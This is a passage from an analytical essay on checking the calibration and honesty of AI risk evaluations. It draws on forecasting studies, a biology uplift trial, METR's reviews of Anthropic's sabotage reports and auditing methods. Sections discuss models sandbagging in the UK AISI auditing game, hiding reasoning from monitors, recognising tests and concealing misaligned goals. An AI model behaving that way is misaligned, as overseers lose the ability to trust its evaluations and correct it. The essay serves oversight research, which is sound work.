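The reliability terms are almost the same, but the analysts were far better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. They also erred in the opposite direction by being underconfident, particularly about difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and officials. A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive, so this result is weak evidence that its staff would be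 cautious too.

Underconfidence is partly correctable. Mandel and Barnes replaced each stated probability f with a more extreme one:

adjusted probability = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. This adjustment reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, but a was fitted to the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. For the overconfident evaluator, an a of 0.5 would turn 90% into the correct 75%, but it would also turn an accurate 60% into 55%.

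About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to settle, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results. When they counted these as partly true, partly false or undecided, the squared error rose to 0.090, which is still good. In the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts could be coded. These forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers, and the forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident. AI evaluators who write "cannot rule out" can expect reviewers to discard many of their statements.

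The evidence on grades is less encouraging. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) tested a version of GRADE, the medical system for rating certainty. Two researchers graded each of 160 bodies of evidence, and the team checked whether the estimated treatment effects stayed stable as later studies came in. They compared how often estimates with each grade stayed stable with how often people who write and use medical reviews expected them to.

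Only the "moderate" grade roughly matched expectations. Estimates with a "high" grade changed more often than people expected, and many of the low grades appeared too strict. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated that a stable estimate had a 56% to 58% chance of having a better grade than an unstable one, depending on the definition of "stable". Guessing would give 50%. The two graders of each body of evidence agreed only moderately.

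The result on low grades may be misleading because the study drew only on topics whose evidence other reviewers had eventually graded "high". This excluded early findings that never led to such strong evidence, and low grades may be best at identifying those. Still, the study is a warning that a careful grading procedure can produce grades that predict very little. It isn't safe to assume that "high confidence" in an AI report means much until someone has checked many such statements against later outcomes.

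### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

AI forecasters have a shorter record, and it includes some large misses. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These are the average probabilities that the participants gave to what happened on four questions about AI:

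| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In all four misses, AI improved faster than most participants expected. The four results aren't independent, because the same progress in language models underlies all of them. Across the 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters clearly beat members of the public but did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm.

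The tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy shows whose long-term predictions to trust. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of risk by 2100. An AI developer that predicts benchmark scores well might similarly be no better than others at judging catastrophic risk.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on a newer expert survey, which closed in December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the post that this was five of 15 problems. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the score, but a score from 15 problems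 is an unreliable measure of how much the model had improved.

Other forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Some had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

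The median forecaster in the survey also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Forecasts on a similar question about persuasion could not be checked, because OpenAI dropped the category during the year. A developer that decides what counts as an outcome can therefore also make a forecast impossible to check.

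### A field trial that left the claim open

Field trials provide some of the best evidence about risk, but they can end without settling the claim. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with dual-use laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

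The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the result doesn't rule out that the models helped.

Suppose an evaluator initially gave a 50% chance that the models doubled the odds, and otherwise assumed they had no effect. A trial of this size would find no significant difference 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Going only by the lack of a significant difference, the evaluator should lower the 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or 40%.

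Other results suggested some benefit from AI. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

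The interval includes a slight reduction in success, no effect and a doubling. A claim that the models tripled beginners' success on such tasks now looks doubtful, but claims that they made no difference or doubled it remain open. More training for participants might also have changed the result, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. The trial also cannot settle claims about the models of late 2026.

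A reviewer should therefore record both claims as unsettled, even though a large and careful trial has tested them. The reviewer can still score two narrower predictions without knowing how much the models helped. Before the trial ended, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high.

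## Checking confidence statements when no outcome is available

Companies usually release a model before anyone can settle the claims behind the release, and some claims stay unsettled even after a large trial. Until the outcome is known, reviewers can't tell whether a confidence statement was accurate. They can still look for signs that the statement differs from what the evaluator believed, such as a threshold that changed after testing or an internal survey with different answers. They can also test the evaluator on other questions whose answers they already know.

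### Commitments made before testing

An evaluator who records in advance which results would change its conclusion can't quietly revise the standard afterwards. For full credit on its criterion about such evidence, STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) requires the report to state whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. As elsewhere in STREAM, a report can meet this requirement by stating that the developer did not.

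In the sample text, a hypothetical developer sends five conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before running its biology tests. The model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of them.

| Condition | Who decides whether the model meets it |
|---|---|
| It beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks. | Anyone with the scores |
| It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. | Anyone with the trial data |
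| Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. | Anyone with the test records |
| Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios. | The developer's staff |
| More than half of an expert panel want stronger protections. | The developer's panel |

If novices improve by 35 points, the developer can't then argue that the gain is too small to matter. It may still change its interpretation if new facts come up, but it has to disclose the change.

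A developer could defeat this by choosing conditions that its model is very unlikely to meet, or by running the tests privately before registering. A third party can prevent the second by withholding some test items until it receives the commitment. The first is harder to prevent, but the third party can also ask the developer to register the results it expects. In the invented report, the developer might register a 10% chance that its model solves at least one very long task. This figure could be dishonest too, but the outcome will be known within days, so a developer that registers many such predictions soon builds up a calibration record.

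In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR recommended more proactive predictions about model performance. In 2026 it still found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

If the conditions are too sensitive to publish, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that states them. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But a developer could publish codes for ten different forecasts and reveal only the forecast that came true, so someone has to keep a register of every code published.

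### Published confidence and internal records

The most direct evidence of what staff believed is what they wrote or told colleagues before publication. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace junior researchers. None of them believed that better supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

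Originally, though, three of the 16 had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thinks the follow-up might have pressured them, but is very uncertain how much this mattered. There may be an innocent explanation, such as some people misreading a question, and Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the model's system card. Still, a reader who sees only "0 of 16" will be more confident than one who also sees that 5 of the 16 changed their answers when asked again.

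In May, METR (2026) found a smaller discrepancy in another Anthropic risk report, which had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one.

Reviewers can also ask a company to confirm specific facts in writing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions, such as that no training had silently reduced a relevant capability. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. By publication, it had interviewed one such employee and noticed no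 substantial inconsistencies.

These comparisons catch a company that publishes more certainty than its staff expressed. They fail if staff don't write down their doubts, which is more likely once staff expect outsiders to read the files. Interviews could reveal those doubts, but they only help if reviewers may use what they hear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research accepted for its work inside OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's private doubts are hard to establish independently, so this rule blocks some of the best evidence about honesty. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

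Internal records can also reveal honest mistakes. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed that these filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people had access, from May 2025 to April 2026. An employee who was sure during those months that the filters covered all traffic would have been wrong.

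### METR's claim-by-claim reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are the closest published example of outsiders grading a developer's argument part by part. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

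| METR's view of the claim | October 2025 (Opus 4 and 4.1) | March 2026 (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

In 2025, METR accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks. It mostly agreed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but simpler reasoning, such as recognising a test, might never appear in writing for a monitor to catch. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4, compared with earlier models. Anthropic used that estimate to rule out a dramatic jump in capability.

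The "uncertain" grade in 2026 was for the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected that models could recognise many test scenarios as artificial. It had also seen low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they might have missed more. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

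METR's May review was harsher. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, written after Anthropic proposed changes, reaches the same verdict. A reader told only that "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would not know that METR found the report's argument inadequate.

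Outside review can catch claims that are stronger than their evidence, whether or not the developer believes them. It works much less well when the developer withholds evidence, because the reviewer may not know what to ask for. The developer can also revise its text until the reviewer is satisfied. During the 2025 review, the count fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had addressed METR's points. Revision improves the published report but hides how overconfident the first draft was. METR (2026) therefore recommends that readers use its review of the February version of the Opus 4.6 report, which it assessed as first received. Anthropic largely agreed with the 2025 reviews, but its report team did not endorse every concern.

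A reviewer's own statements may also be less than candid if the developer controls publication. METR's terms have changed a good deal in a year:

| Work | What companies could do |
|---|---|
| 2025 sabotage review | Anthropic checked the text before publication and changed nothing. |
| March 2026 sabotage review | Anthropic could veto publication. METR reworded one minor issue to protect confidential information. |
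| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone announcing it, but couldn't block the report. |
| Work inside Anthropic from October 2026 | Anthropic can request limited redactions but can't block publication. |

The third row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because a company could leave without this being disclosed, readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left when it disliked the findings. METR also discloses that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. This unusually frank disclosure is a good reason not to treat silence in such a report as approval.

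The newest arrangement is better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. If the arrangement works, withheld evidence should be easier to notice.

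### Questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts when nobody can yet check their answers to the real questions. The experts also answer "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain the true value for only five of ten seed questions, the organisers can give that expert little or no weight on the real questions, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 times.

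Cooke scores experts on statistical accuracy, meaning how plausible their results would be if they were well calibrated, and on informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. He multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, experts get their best long-run score by stating their true beliefs.

Credentials do not guarantee that an expert is well calibrated. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level, though 25 of the studies had at least one expert who passed. Finding the well-calibrated experts seems to require testing them on questions from their own field. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Experts' results on general-knowledge questions also did not predict how well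 they did in their own field.

For an AI evaluation, a seed question might ask how many of 40 withheld tasks the model solved, or what an outside team scored with better tools. Seed questions are better at exposing overconfidence than lies, because an evaluator can answer them sincerely and exaggerate only on the claim that affects the release. Organisers could partly prevent this by drawing seed questions from claims that affected earlier models' releases and have since been settled, if the evaluator doesn't know the answers.

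Laboratories have a similar practice called proficiency testing. An organiser sends many laboratories identical samples and compares their results with a reference value. For laboratories that calibrate instruments, the comparison often includes the uncertainty that each laboratory states:

E = (reported value − reference value) ÷ √(stated uncertainty² + reference uncertainty²)

An E between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose an organiser gives several AI evaluators the same model and tasks, and careful repeated runs have established a reference score of 83, give or take 3. An evaluator who reports 71, give or take 4, gets an E of −12 ÷ 5, or −2.4, and fails. If the same evaluator had reported 71, give or take 12, E would have been −0.97 and the evaluator would have passed.

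The test therefore detects false precision, but evaluators can pass it by stating very wide margins, much as they can flag everything as "low confidence". They can also take unusual care when they recognise the sample, or copy each other's answers. To prevent this, some organisers disguise samples as ordinary work, and American rules forbid clinical laboratories from discussing their results with each other before the deadline. No regular scheme of this kind appears to exist for AI evaluators.

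### Planted capabilities

Neither of these tests shows whether an evaluator would notice a capability that a model was hiding. Organisers can test this by training a model to hide a capability and seeing whether evaluators find it. The UK AI Security Institute did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to work out which ones.

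The second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the ordinary ones. Different prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Further training did, even with one correct demonstration of the task. But the same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was one of the underperforming ones.

Given this result, an evaluator using methods like these should not be very confident in saying "we would have noticed if the model was holding back." The statement "we trained the model on the task, so any such underperformance is probably gone" has better support, though models that learn to hide abilities on their own might respond differently to training.

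Planted capabilities can also catch an evaluator who exaggerates how hard they looked. If a team claims 200 hours of elicitation but misses something that a serious search would find in ten, the claim is doubtful. The test doesn't work if the team knows which models have planted capabilities and searches those harder. It can also be too easy. Anthropic cited successful audits of a model with planted misbehaviour as support for its alignment tests, but METR was not surprised that auditors caught behaviour so broad, common and easily triggered. METR thought the result revealed little about rarer or subtler problems.

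Testing only a few models is another weakness. An evaluator who finds the planted capability in all five models could still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, since an evaluator with that rate would succeed five times in a row 5% of the time.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 as a way to reward honesty without known answers. The organiser uses each person's report to predict another person's report, and scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule.

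Suppose two evaluators, A and B, separately examine whether a developer's elicitation was adequate. It was weak in half of all past cases, and each evaluator reaches the right answer 80% of the time. If A finds that it was weak, there is a 68% chance that B does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If A finds that it was adequate, that chance is 32%. The organiser therefore turns a report of "weak" from A into a 68% prediction that B will report "weak", and a report of "adequate" into a 32% prediction. These are A's expected penalties, measured by squared error, when A has found that the elicitation was weak:

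| A's report | If B is honest | If B always writes "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" (honest) | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| "Adequate" (dishonest) | 0.35 | 0.10 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, so the check catches a lone evaluator who shades a report to please a client. But if both always write "adequate", each gets a penalty of 0.10, lower than the 0.22 each would get if both were honest. Two evaluators who want the developer's next contract could both do this with little or no coordination.

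The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know such probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for the answer is:

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 100 evaluators assess the same elicitation. On average (using a geometric mean), they predict that 15% will call it weak, but 30% do. Under the first term of the score, everyone who wrote "weak" gets ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and everyone who wrote "adequate" gets ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

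The formula gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Someone who thinks the elicitation was weak will take their own opinion as a sign that others think so too. They will expect "weak" to be more common than the group predicts, so they will expect the honest answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. His proof assumes a very large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have observed.

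AI evaluation doesn't meet these assumptions, because only a handful of organisations get deep access to an unreleased model. If only one of five evaluators answers "weak", that answer's share is 20% when the organiser includes that evaluator's own report, so the evaluator's score depends mostly on their own answer. When the organiser leaves that report out, the share is zero and the score is infinitely bad.

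The evaluators also know each other. People from METR and SecureBio wrote STREAM together, and METR had permission during its 2025 review to discuss Apollo Research's observations of an early version of Opus 4. Such conversations probably improve the reviews, but two evaluators with the same inadequate tools would both sincerely report "adequate" and score well.

These scoring methods can penalize the most valuable reports. Suppose A finds an obscure fault in the developer's tools and thinks there is only a 20% chance that B will report "weak". A's expected penalty is then 0.39 for reporting honestly and 0.17 for hiding the fault. This is a serious defect in a field whose main worry is what everyone else has missed. The methods seem better suited to an anonymous survey of a developer's own staff, if hundreds of them know the evaluation well and none has seen a fault that all the others missed.

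### What attestation can prove

Hardware attestation uses a special chip to certify which software, model and test items produced a result. The chip computes hashes of all three and runs the test in a protected area that the machine's operator can't alter. It then signs the hashes and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A reader can check the signature and compare the model's hash with that of the released version. Cryptographers are also developing mathematical proofs that provide similar evidence without requiring trust in the chip, but these still take a great deal of computation for large models.

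In the invented report, attestation could prove that the score of 83 came from the stated model, tasks and settings. This would catch a developer that tested a weaker model or edited the result, but not one that ran the test many times and reported only the lowest score. If chance moves the score by about two points from run to run, the lowest of 20 runs will be about four points below the average, and it will still have a valid signature. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to a number of runs beforehand, or the system would have to keep a log of runs that the developer can't edit.

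The technology also has to resist the company that operates it. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use in *Beyond Training* (2026). The threats include operators who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running. Some commercial technology exists for 15 of the methods, but Ansari rated none as adequate against an operator with a state's capabilities.

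Even perfect hardware attestation can't show whether evaluators hold the confidence they state. A chip's signature on "we are 95% confident" would prove only that someone had entered those words. Attestation can, however, give an honest evaluator better grounds for high confidence in a score, because nobody has to rely on the developer's claim about which model the evaluator tested.

### Standards and audit duties

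AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for independent evaluators. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published its own principles for applying it. SecureBio keeps control of its analysis, discloses which versions of a model it could use, and explains how limited access probably affected its judgement of the risk. If it considers its access insufficient to assess some aspect of capability or safety, it says so in its public report. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

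Some of SecureBio's other practices check single elements of an evaluation. It keeps a private set of tasks and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it has shared, which can reveal that a developer trained on the shared ones. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion, so readers can follow how its views change, which is rarely possible with a developer's report. But SecureBio doesn't commit to grading its confidence in each finding.

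SecureBio's commitment to publish may also depend on the client. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closer to checking individual parts. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four separate claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Its reports will also list the questions it could not assess. However, the four claims are broad claims about safety, and each depends on many smaller ones.

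Illinois's law on advanced AI requires audits starting in 2028, while California's SB 53 does not require them. Whether such audits cover the confidence stated in each part of an evaluation depends on what the auditors must examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer whose framework doesn't require confidence statements can pass without making any.

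None of these standards and laws appears to require a reviewer to check confidence statements for honesty. An auditor with access to internal records could do this with fairly little effort by picking ten confidence statements at random from a model report and asking to see what staff had written about each one before publication.
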